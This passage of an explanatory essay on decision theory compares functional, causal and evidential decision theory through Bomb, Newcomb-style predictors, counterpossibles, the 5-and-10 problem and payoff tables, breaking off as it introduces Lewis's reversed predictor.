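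The calculation also requires Fiona to trust the predictor almost completely. Suppose that, before looking into the boxes, she thought there was one chance in 10,000 that he was a fraud who put a bomb in every Left box. With V at $10 million, returning "Left" would cost her about $1,000 on average, so she would take Right. Schmied remarks that anyone who found themselves in such an unlikely situation should wonder whether they had gone crazy. The example stipulates that Fiona has no such doubts, but a real person might have them, which may partly explain their reluctance to take Left.

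### Perhaps she is the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) agrees that Fiona takes Left but denies that she knows she will burn. The predictor made his forecast by simulating her, and the simulated agent saw the same bomb and note. If the simulated agent couldn't tell she was in a simulation, the agent looking at the boxes can't be sure she isn't in one. If she is, nobody burns when she chooses Left, because the predictor sees her choice and leaves the real box empty.

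The post compares this to waking up in one of two identical white rooms, chosen by a coin toss. A box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. The agent can't tell how the coin landed, so there is no point in asking what she should do if it landed tails.

If this is right, taking Left in Bomb doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs, because the agent isn't certain what would happen if she took Left. But whether Left is a good bet depends on how likely she is to be the simulation, which depends on what she is disposed to do. If she is disposed to take Left, her simulated self sees a bomb and her real self almost never does, so on seeing a bomb she should be almost certain that she is simulated. If she is disposed to take Right, both selves see a bomb, and she has an even chance of being real if she treats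 the two experiences as equally likely.

Suppose that Carl expects to take Right, and that he cares about his real self even if he is only the simulation. He thinks Left has a 50% chance of saving his real self $100 and a 50% chance of burning him to death, so he takes Right. If he expected to take Left, he would think he was almost certainly the simulation, and Left would look safe. In both cases he does what he already expected to do, so the argument gives him no reason to change his mind. It has more effect on Eve, who evaluates each act on the supposition that she performs it. If she takes Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, so she takes Left. Treutlein suggested a similar way for Eve to resist the termite letter.

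The argument also assumes that the simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. A commenter on MacAskill's post considers an agent who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice matters to her only if she is real. In that case Left would burn her to death, so she should take Right.

The argument also fails for some kinds of predictor. A commenter on the 2025 post imagines one who studies the agent's brain and deduces what she will do without simulating her. FDT still recommends Left, but the agent can no longer be a simulation. One could answer that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious, but this claim is controversial. Fiona's own calculation doesn't depend on it, because she takes Left even if she is certain that she is real. Defending FDT in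 every version of the case therefore requires an argument that works even when she has this certainty.

### One death in a trillion trillion

Abram Demski, who defends FDT and commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, argues that a problem that specifies an error rate also implies something about how agents come to face it. He thinks we should judge a choice by its average result across all the cases this process might produce, not just those in which something has gone wrong. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns to death and the others each save $100. Demski compares critics to a gambler who takes a bet at superb odds, loses, and concludes that the bet was irrational. Another commenter, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares them to people who call the victims of a plane crash morons for boarding the plane.

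Neither comparison quite fits, because Fiona knows about the bomb and can still take the other box, whereas the passengers didn't know that their plane would crash and the gambler can no longer withdraw his bet. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that this plane will crash, and boards it because people who always board their planes usually arrive safely. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes this objection, arguing that it doesn't matter how rarely the situation arises, because the agent knows when she acts that burning herself will bring her no benefit.

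The same post adds a case in which FDT requires the agent to injure herself seriously even though the predictor has made no mistake. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate simulates the agent to find out whether she would painfully cut off her own leg, for no further benefit, thirty years after waking. He wakes her only if he predicts that she would. She has now been awake for thirty years.

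Let W be the value to her of waking up and L the harm to her of losing the leg. An agent who would cut it off gets 0.999 × (W − L) on average, and one who wouldn't gets 0.001 × W. Under FDT, she should cut it off if L is less than about 99.9% of W. Demski's gambler example doesn't help here, because nothing has gone wrong that she could blame on bad luck. She is in the hitchhiker's position, with a leg in place of the $1,000 and thirty years in place of the drive to the city. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because being the kind of person who pays saved her life will find it hard to explain why this agent should keep her leg.

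### Reading the bomb as a game

Another defence of Fiona treats Bomb as a game between the agent and the predictor, and compares the predictor to a criminal who can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, he has wasted his effort and risked arrest, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company with a firm policy of refusing is almost never attacked. Very occasionally he misjudges one, and it loses its data because it won't pay $100. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left when the bomb is there. The main difference from Bomb is that the predictor now has a motive.

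In games, a policy that is good overall often requires a bad move in some situations. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. If the proposer knows that the responder rejects insulting offers, he will usually make a fair one. But if he misjudges her and offers $1 out of $100, she has to give up a dollar to follow her policy.

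On this view, the critics judge Fiona's act by how it does in the branch of the game she is in, while her defenders judge it by how her policy does across all branches. Game theorists have long disputed whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed to deter. Many accept only *subgame-perfect* plans, which remain best from every point the game could reach, including points it would reach only by mistake. By that standard, the company should pay once its data is encrypted, and the agent should take Right. Demski says his own approach optimises the whole strategy without this requirement.

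Treating Bomb as a game therefore doesn't show that Fiona is right, but it does make her seem less strange, since many people admire a company that won't pay criminals or a person who rejects an insulting offer. But real companies and people have reputations to protect, which gives even Carl a reason to refuse. MacAskill removed any such reason by making his agent the last person in the universe.

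### What each side must hold

Critics who condemn Fiona's choice need the premise that an act's rationality depends only on outcomes that are still possible given everything the agent knows when she acts. The same premise implies that the hitchhiker should keep her $1,000 once she reaches the city. MacAskill makes this easier to accept by assessing acts and dispositions separately. He thinks it can be right to become the sort of person who refuses blackmail or pays the driver, even though the act itself is wrong. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar separation, granting that agents who take one box are better off on average but denying that decision theory is about what kind of agent to be.

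To defend her choice, functional decision theorists need the premise that an act is rational if it belongs to the policy that looks best when we ignore what the agent has just observed. They must add that she should follow the policy even when she knows she is in the branch where it leaves her worse off, so outcomes she knows are no longer possible still count. Schmied's commitment theory doesn't need this premise, because it doesn't call taking Left rational, but he says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment with their life at stake.

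Someone who wants to pay the driver but not burn to death might compromise by keeping to a policy only if it has left her better off than she would have been without it. The hitchhiker then pays, because being someone who pays got her out of the desert. The agent facing the bomb takes Right, because being someone who takes Left has brought her nothing. But under this rule she would also pay any blackmailer whose letter reached her. A good predictor would foresee this, so the letters would no longer come only by mistake.

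## When does a prediction depend on the choice?

Fiona, who follows FDT, refuses to pay the blackmailer and takes the box with the bomb because she supposes the predictor would have made a different forecast if her decision function had returned something else. This assumption is easy to accept when the predictor simulated her almost perfectly, but most people who forecast each other's choices use much cruder methods. FDT therefore needs an account of which forecasts depend on an agent's decision function, and its defenders admit that they don't yet have a full one.

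### Simulations, books and eye colour

The simplest case is a predictor who runs a copy of Fiona's reasoning. If her function returned "both boxes", the copy would return it too, so in Newcomb's problem she takes one box. But FDT doesn't require the predictor to understand how she thinks. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares let Death look up her location in an appointment book. They hold that if she thinks the book is reliable, then in her view the entry depends on what her function returns, and it reads "Damascus" because she decides to stay there.

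Suppose a predictor goes by eye colour alone, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and Fiona, a functional agent, has blue eyes. Her eyes would be blue whatever her decision function returned, so the prediction doesn't depend on her choice, and she takes both boxes.

Fiona therefore needs some idea of why the predictor is usually right, not just evidence of a good record. A book compiled by checking people's eye colour might be right 99% of the time, but she should ignore it.

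| What the predictor goes by | Does the forecast depend on her function? | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| A simulation of her reasoning | Yes | One box |
| A reliable book of her choices | Yes, according to Levinstein and Soares | One box |
| Her eye colour | No | Both boxes |
| Her nationality | No, or only slightly | Usually both boxes |
| A gene she was born with | No | Both boxes |

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that most predictors belong in the lower rows. A predictor might know where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It might have seen how she behaved in the past, or have painted the transparent box her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it behind. None of these predictors runs anything like her algorithm, and they need only do slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb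 problem. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, even though one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. He also doubts that one-boxing ever appealed to people because they thought the predictor was running a simulation.

In his reply to MacAskill, Demski is willing to take both boxes against some of these predictors. One-boxing loses much of its appeal once the agent knows the predictor's method. If Fiona knows that she is English and that the predictor bases its prediction on nationality, she knows that the opaque box is empty. With the same knowledge, even Eve, who follows EDT, takes both boxes, because her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents. Eve would take one box only if she didn't know her nationality and her choice were evidence about it.

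Usually an agent doesn't know how the predictor works. Let c be Fiona's credence that the forecast depends on her function and is 99% accurate. If it does, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing, and if it doesn't, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less. One-boxing is therefore better when

c × 979,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

which means when c is above about 0.1%. FDT recommends two-boxing only to agents who are almost certain that the predictor relies on something other than their reasoning. This answers much of MacAskill's complaint about how often FDT would recommend two boxes, but not his complaint that the method shouldn't matter.

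Demski adds that even a forecast based on nationality might depend a little on Fiona's function. Suppose she is Scottish, and a fairy tale that one Scot in ten hears as a child partly explains her decision. If her function returned something else, the other Scots who heard the tale might also choose differently. A predictor who goes by what most Scots do would then change his forecast only if Scots were already almost evenly divided.

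### A jump in the advice

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice must change abruptly at an arbitrary point. He imagines a physical process, like the smoking lesion, that makes people inclined to take one box and also affects whether the opaque box contains money. Nobody makes a forecast, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then adds an onlooker who examines the process, sees that it will lead someone to take one box, and fills the opaque box for that reason. MacAskill assumes that FDT now recommends taking one box, because there is a predictor. But there are many cases in between, in which the onlooker only partly understands what he is doing, so at some point in the series a tiny change in the onlooker reverses FDT's advice.

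A functional decision theorist could recommend taking both boxes throughout. If the process is a gene, the onlooker who reads it learns about the gene, which would have been the same whatever Fiona's function returned. But a predictor who scans Fiona's brain also reads a physical state that leads to her choice. FDT has to say that the brain scan tracks her function and the gene test doesn't, but a series of cases also connects these two. The predictor might read her genes, then her genes and upbringing, then her temperament, and so on up to a complete brain scan.

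Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has thresholds. An act worth 0.999 loses to an act worth 1, and a slight change in the problem can reverse their order. But at such a threshold the two acts are worth almost the same, so it hardly matters which the agent picks. If dependence is all or nothing, by contrast, one-boxing jumps from being worth $1,000 less than two-boxing to being worth $979,000 more.

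His reply works better if dependence comes in degrees. Let k be the amount by which the chance of a full box rises when Fiona supposes that her function returns "one box" instead of "both boxes". One-boxing is worth k × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than two-boxing. As the predictor gets better at modelling her, k could rise gradually from 0 to 0.98. The advice would change from two-boxing to one-boxing at k = 0.001, where the two options are equally good. Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors weaken dependence without eliminating it, but nobody has explained how to measure k for a half-competent predictor.

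### The calculator with the minus signs

MacAskill argues that even a predictor who simulates the agent raises a problem, because there is no objective fact about whether two devices compute the same function. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that works in the same way, except that it displays a minus sign wherever the ordinary one displays none, and omits it wherever the ordinary one displays it. If the sign means "negative" in the foreign land, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses the answer's sign, so the two compute different functions. If it means "positive" there, they compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and that which function each computes is a matter of interpretation. Whether Fiona should take one box would then depend on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor's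 simulation.

One reply is that it is enough for Fiona if a fixed translation makes the two devices' answers match for every input, even if the devices are not the same in any deeper sense. Adding or removing a minus sign translates between the calculators, so anyone who knows the rule can read one display and know what the other shows. Similarly, a simulation is equally good whether it prints its forecast in French or English.

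This makes matches too easy to find unless something limits the translations. If a coin in Fiona's pocket shows heads, and "heads" translates as "one box", the coin agrees with her when she takes one box, but it doesn't depend on her decision. Requiring agreement over many inputs excludes the coin, but MacAskill expects that complicated systems would still match by accident. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as Fiona's algorithm, she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to the boxes.

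Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this result, and calls the problem a big challenge for FDT. He thinks other views need such an account too. For example, anyone who believes that a mind is a kind of computation needs facts about which computations a physical system is running in order to say whether it is suffering. This gives them a reason to expect a solution, but doesn't supply one. Levinstein and Soares also need a theory of similarity between algorithms, because a predictor with a decent but imperfect model of Fiona computes a slightly different function from the one she does. They say that no full theory of this kind exists.

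### Supposing that a function returned something else

Even when the predictor computes exactly Fiona's function, she can evaluate two-boxing only by supposing that a function which returns "one box" returned "both boxes". This supposition is a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

The supposition contradicts mathematics, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. If the function returns "one box", then it is also true that the function returns "one box" or the moon is made of cheese. If we also assume that the function does not return "one box", it follows that the moon is made of cheese. Schwarz points out that, by the same steps, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, contain a million dollars and contain a round square, so Fiona could draw no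 useful conclusion from the supposition.

MacAskill adds that the nearest world in which a sum has a different answer might have no atoms or electrons, since the laws of nature depend on mathematics. Such a world would have no value to Fiona, no matter how many boxes she took.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians who didn't know whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 (the twin prime conjecture) could still reason sensibly about what would follow if the conjecture were false. Fiona also only needs to know how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output, which doesn't require imagining every kind of impossibility. People are fairly good at thinking about how others will predict them.

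The analogy covers only part of the problem. A mathematician who is unsure about a conjecture is considering something that might be true, but Fiona must say what would have happened if her function had not returned "one box", even when she is almost certain that it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the question in their calculations by giving the agent a graph that already shows what depends on her function's output. CDT also starts from a graph, and Demski compares the two theories on this point. Pearl worked out how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done this for the extra arrows FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares think this may be the largest open problem for their theory.

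### Probabilities that no longer add up

Schwarz also objects in his referee report that Fiona's revised credences are incoherent, meaning that they break the laws of probability. Those laws require an agent who is certain of some statements to be certain of everything they imply. While Fiona supposes that her function returns "both boxes", she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since she needs it to count her money. Arithmetic and the function's definition imply that the function does not return "both boxes", so she should give this a probability of 1. But under her supposition its probability is 0.

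This matters to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that James Joyce's 1999 representation theorem, which covers EDT and CDT, also covers FDT. A representation theorem starts from conditions on an agent's preferences, such as that she doesn't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It shows that if she meets the conditions, she maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. Philosophers value such theorems because they support a decision rule without relying on intuitions about strange cases.

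Schwarz thinks FDT violates the theorem's first two conditions. The theorem requires credences to stay coherent under a supposition, and Fiona's don't. It also requires an agent who supposes an act to be certain, under that supposition, that the act occurs. Fiona breaks this condition when she considers refusing a blackmailer, because no letter arrives in most of the scenarios she imagines.

He also asks whether Fiona, when she supposes that FDT recommends a different act in Newcomb's problem, may hold fixed what it recommends in an unrelated problem. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act in Newcomb's problem because of the benefits of acting differently in the other one.

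Schwarz doesn't think a representation theorem is essential. Without one, Fiona can still calculate expected utilities from her graph. But FDT then lacks a general argument that CDT and EDT have, and the case for it depends more on particular examples.

### Reading "my decision function" as a description

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most people can follow FDT without supposing anything impossible. The phrase "my decision function" can name one particular function, or it can describe whichever function the agent uses. A particular function could not have returned a different output. But the agent could have used a different function, so in the second sense "my decision function" could have returned something else. In the same way, the number of planets is eight but could have been nine, even though the number eight could not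 have been nine.

On this reading, Fiona can suppose that her function returns "both boxes" without contradicting mathematics. This is also the natural reading for people, who seldom know exactly which function describes how they decide. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this reading gives the answers FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

The impossibility arises again for an agent who is certain which function she uses and would remain certain whatever its output. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might be like this, as might a philosopher convinced enough of a decision theory to follow it whatever it recommended. Yudkowsky and Soares usually describe Fiona as this kind of agent. Like theories based on dispositions, the descriptive reading has trouble with twins who came to reason the same way independently.

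For agents like these, Kocurek answers Schwarz by distinguishing the language the theorist uses to state the laws of probability from the language the agent thinks in. An agent who supposes a contradiction may be using "not" in an unusual way. The agent's credences still obey the laws when the theorist describes them with the ordinary "not". On this view, supposing something impossible amounts to reinterpreting some of one's words so that the impossible sentence is true.

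This approach would answer Schwarz's objection about coherence, but not his point that Fiona imagines refusing a blackmailer by imagining that no letter comes. It also makes FDT's advice depend on a choice of interpretation. Someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, by letting the plus sign stand for a slightly different operation, would still have to decide whether it stands for that operation in one calculator or in every calculator. Kocurek accepts that the approach is not a complete theory.

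### A program that takes $5 instead of $10

The difficulty also affects simple programs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that can take $5 or $10 and reasons by searching for mathematical proofs, including proofs about its own code. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so would leave it with more money than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. No predictor is involved, and the agent should clearly take the $10.

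Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0". The program can prove P as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The program will find it and take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
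4. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the program's code, so the program can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. If the search runs for long enough, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but here it leads the agent to the worse choice. The agent proves that the $10 would be worthless, which is true only because the agent doesn't take it. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* explains the mistake by restating the agent's rule as "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". This rule wrongly treats a proof that the agent will do something as a reason to do it.

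*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the programmer has told the agent to look for one arbitrary statement, so the result may not be very interesting. *Embedded Agency* also considers an agent that looks for any proof about what its actions lead to and then picks the better action. It can still go wrong, depending on which proof it finds first. Making the agent slightly unsure about its situation often doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake when reasoning about that case.

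Demski thinks that CDT and EDT will face similar problems when the agent is a program that can prove what it will do. Carl, who follows CDT, may therefore not be safe, even though he treats his act as an intervention and sees that taking the $10 would get him $10. The example shows how an agent can misjudge an option if it reasons about it by ordinary proof.

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Demski regards it as substantial progress on Schwarz's problem, because it has many of the advantages of ordinary probability without requiring certainty about everything that known facts imply. But he says it has so far produced only conditional probabilities about an agent's own output. These are closer to what EDT uses than to what FDT needs, and Fiona can't use them to work out what would have happened if her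 function had returned something else.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds that agents built on this method can fall into the $5 trap as well. The method works like a betting market, in which bad predictions lose money. If the agent never takes the $10, a bet that taking it would be disastrous never loses money, so the agent can keep that false belief. One attempted fix is to make the agent take every available action with a small probability, which gives it evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid.

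However, such experiments can mislead an agent about predictors. Suppose a predictor can foresee what the agent usually does, but not when it will experiment. If the agent usually takes one box, the opaque box is full even when it tries taking both. Taking both then appears to pay $1,000 more, so the agent learns to behave like Carl.

### The button and the psychopath

Even without a general theory, Fiona can act if someone gives her a graph. Her choice then depends largely on that graph, as two examples from Levinstein and Soares show.

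In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of people are psychopaths, a world without them is worth 10 to her, and dying is worth −100.

Carl treats psychopathy as a fixed fact about himself that influences whether he presses. As he becomes more inclined to press, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, so pressing looks worse. With these numbers, he reaches equilibrium when he thinks there is about a 9% chance that he is a psychopath, and at that point he is unlikely to press but still might.

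Levinstein and Soares draw Fiona's graph with an arrow from her decision function to psychopathy. They reason that being a psychopath consists in being disposed to do certain things, and that her function determines those dispositions. If the function returned "press", she would be a psychopath and would die, so pressing is worth −100 and she refrains. They accept that people are born psychopaths or not, and that pressing can't cause anyone to become one.

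The paper also mentions another way to draw the graph, in which psychopathy acts on her behaviour directly and bypasses her reasoning. Her function's output then has no effect on whether she is a psychopath. Whenever that output controls what she does, her chance of being one is still 1%, so pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 and she presses. The two graphs differ only in their assumption about what psychopathy is, and FDT doesn't determine which is right.

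### The despot and the shaky hand

Joyce's Murder Lesion is a harder case. An agent is aiming a gun at the despot Alfred. She cares only about the effect on her country, which is worth 10 if she shoots and hits, −30 if she shoots and misses, and 0 if she doesn't shoot. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands tremble. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and all of them miss, while 10% of people without it shoot, and all of them hit.

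If Carl thinks he has a 20% chance of having the lesion, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so it looks better than doing nothing. But shooting is evidence of the lesion. Out of 100 people, 16 have the lesion and shoot, and 8 shoot without having it. The chance of having the lesion is 2/3 for someone who shoots and 1/19 for someone who doesn't.

Carl reaches equilibrium when shooting is worth exactly 0, which happens when his credence in the lesion is 0.25. Let s be his credence that he will shoot. Then:

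s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/19 = 0.25

This gives s ≈ 0.32. Levinstein and Soares say that causal agents shoot with a probability of 25% however strong the correlation is, but this figure is right only if the correlation is nearly perfect. In that case, Carl's credence that he will shoot equals his credence that he has the lesion, and he loses an average of 0.25 × 30 = 7.5. With the stated percentages, the expected value of shooting is −16.7, so Carl loses about 5.4 on average, while Eve refrains and loses nothing.

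FDT is a fixed function, and a lesion can't change what a fixed function returns for given inputs. So Fiona shouldn't just replace Carl's Act node with her decision function and draw an arrow to it from the lesion. The lesion must affect her behaviour in some other way that isn't specified in the story.

Levinstein and Soares suggest that everyone has one of two programs. With probability y, the shooting program shoots automatically and the abstaining program abstains automatically. Otherwise, both follow FDT. People with the lesion are more likely to have the shooting program, and people without it are more likely to have the abstaining one.

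FDT's recommendation makes no difference when a program acts automatically. With probability 1 − y it does control the act, and this is equally likely for people with and without the lesion. The chance of having the lesion in those cases is therefore still 20%. So the gain from recommending "shoot" instead of "abstain" is:

(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2y

This gain is positive whenever y is below 1, so Fiona shoots. If y is 0.9, the gain is only 0.2. Levinstein and Soares accept that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, but they attribute the difference to automatic behaviour that no recommendation could change.

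This model doesn't fit the stated percentages if everybody follows FDT. When FDT recommends shooting, the shooting rates among people with and without the lesion add up to 2 − y, which is at least 100%, but in Joyce's story they add up to 90%. So the figures must come mostly from people who decide in some other way, as in the smoking lesion problem.

A different model matches the percentages exactly and reverses the answer. Suppose everyone follows FDT, but 20% of people with the lesion and 90% of people without it lose their nerve after deciding to shoot. If FDT recommends shooting, 16 people in 100 shoot and miss, while 8 shoot and hit. Shooting is then worth 0.16 × (−30) + 0.08 × 10 = −4, so Fiona abstains. If the choice is whether to *try* to shoot, Carl and Eve also calculate −4 and abstain, because trying is not evidence of the lesion.

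Levinstein and Soares say that the correct answer in Murder Lesion can depend on how the details are filled in, and that no version they know of creates a problem for FDT. This protects FDT from the counterexample, but it also leaves the theory without a recommendation until someone specifies how the agent's brain works.

### Choosing a rule instead of an act

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) offers a more systematic way to draw these graphs. Each ordinary variable gets an extra node for its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the forecast's mechanism, and FDT intervenes on the rule.

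They also separate two features of FDT: the agent picks a rule without first updating on what she has observed, which they call being *updateless*, and she uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. In their twin prisoner's dilemma, both players run the same source code. Intervening on the physical program in one machine leaves the other machine unchanged, but a logical intervention changes what the code does wherever it runs, so it changes the twin's choice too.

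Combining these features in different ways gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
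| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT recommends taking one box in both of the box problems, without requiring the agent to suppose anything impossible. Of these three problems, only the twin problem requires logical causation. But like the causal version of Meacham's theory, updateless CDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor made the prediction before the agent existed.

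MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn the right graph. For EDT, she can observe similar agents in the same situation and record what happens to them. For CDT, she would have to assign acts to those agents at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. For updateless CDT, she would assign decision rules instead of acts. Assigning rules is also a practical way to test many predictors. If someone gives people new decision rules before the forecast, a predictor who simulates those people will change his forecasts, but one who tests their genes won't.

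An agent cannot learn from any experiment of this kind what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent using it could learn what it needs to know. They suggest that updateless EDT may be an adequate substitute. It requires only observed correlations, and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion.

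### Pragmatic FDT

A proposal from 2026, called pragmatic FDT, replaces the general theory of dependence with a search for matches that the agent can test. She decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much it is worth, and treats this as the default.
2. She looks for processes in the world that probably match her own way of deciding, allowing for differences in notation.
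3. For each match, she finds the way of deciding that would be best if the other process followed it too. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world ignores her.
4. She adopts the best option that beats the default. If there is none, she follows CDT.

The functional agent looks for matches to her own decision procedure in the same way that programmers check whether two programs do the same thing. An exact copy of her code is an easy case. If two programs are designed differently, she can run both on many inputs and look for one that gives different outputs. She can also check a predictor's record with randomised trials, to make sure that he isn't relying on a gene. She then cooperates with a copy of herself, takes one box against a simulator, and smokes in the lesion problem. She takes both boxes against a predictor who reads a gene,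 even if he is right 99.9% of the time.

This proposal handles the minus-sign calculators well. It also avoids MacAskill's example of the US economy, because Fiona needs a match that she can find, test and use to her advantage, and nobody has found one in the economy. Its advice still changes along his series of predictors, and can change more than once. An agent clever enough to detect when she is in a simulation would take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality. Defenders of the proposal don't find such changes arbitrary, because each occurs where a usable match appears or disappears.

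The default needs more care than the four steps suggest. An agent who expects to take one box is 99% sure that the box is full. CDT then values two-boxing at $991,000, more than the $990,000 she expects from one-boxing, so she would reject the match and take both boxes. To get the intended answer, she must calculate the default with the credence she would have if she were going to follow CDT. Two-boxing is then worth only $11,000.

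The third step also keeps the problematic supposition. Fiona still has to imagine deciding differently and the matching process changing with her, even when she knows exactly which function both compute. Under pragmatic FDT, she stops reasoning before she reaches a contradiction, much as a CDT agent cuts the causal arrows into an act. This should work for most simulators and copies, but it fails against a predictor who rewards her for choosing her second-best option instead of her best.

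## What it means for one decision theory to outperform another

Yudkowsky and Soares have no full account of dependence, but they still prefer FDT. Their main argument is that FDT agents do much better than CDT and EDT agents across a range of problems. Critics doubt that this is true, and that it would settle which theory is correct even if it were. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sides measure success.

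### Two ways of keeping score

One way to compare theories is by the average payoff their followers would get if many followers of each theory faced the same problem. Another is to hold fixed whatever has already happened, such as the forecast or a coin toss, and ask which act would then have the highest payoff. The table applies both measures to eleven problems. It assumes that half of all agents have the smoking lesion, that 10% of houses have termites, and that burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million.

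| Problem | EDT: act and average | CDT: act and average | FDT: act and average | What pays most once the situation is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box, $990,000 | Both, $11,000 | One box, $990,000 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate, $1,000,000 | Defect, $1,000 | Cooperate, $1,000,000 | Defecting, by $1,000 |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain, $500,000 | Smoke, $501,000 | Smoke, $501,000 | Smoking, by $1,000 |
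| Termite letter | Pay, −$100,900 | Refuse, −$100,000 | Refuse, −$100,000 | Refusing, by $1,000 |
| Death and the random coin | Buy the coin, $499 | Pick a city, $0 | Buy the coin, $499 | The city without Death |
| Boxes for sale | Buy nothing, $0 | Buy one, −$0.25 | Buy nothing, $0 | A full box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse, −$990,000 | Refuse, −$990,000 | Pay, −$10,990 | Refusing, by $1,000 |
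| Transparent boxes | Both, $11,000 | Both, $11,000 | One box, $990,010 | Both boxes, by $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse, $0 | Refuse, $0 | Pay, $4,950 | Refusing, by $100 |
| Blackmail, 0.09% errors | Pay, −$1,000 | Pay, −$1,000 | Refuse, −$900 | Paying, by $999,000 |
| Bomb | Right, −$100 | Right, −$100 | Left, almost $0 | Right, by $9,999,900 |

FDT has the highest average payoff, or ties for it, in every row. In the smoking lesion and the termite letter, Eve, who follows EDT, gives up money on both measures. The second measure doesn't favor Carl, who follows CDT, when he meets Death or the seller of boxes. He always goes to the city where Death is waiting, and three times in four he buys an empty box, which is the worst thing he could do in his situation.

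The measures conflict in the other seven problems. Fiona, who follows FDT, has the highest average or ties with Eve for it, but a different act would give her a better outcome in the situation she is actually in.

Schwarz prefers a test closer to the second measure. He would judge a theory by how well its advice works across many decision problems, no matter how agents came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents on this test, though he says he cannot prove it is the right one.

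FDT's lead on the first measure should also be treated with some caution, because FDT's defenders designed or popularised many of these problems. The table also omits Murder Lesion, where Levinstein and Soares accept that functional agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long pointed to their higher average payoffs and asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz says this is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at any length in his book defending EDT.

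Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. He argued that they are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers had to accept this reply. They would have to if a predictor could make the followers of *any* theory poor by rewarding whatever the theory calls irrational. So he imagined a predictor who changes sides, and who now fills the opaque box only if he predicts the choice that EDT condemns. There are three possibilities:

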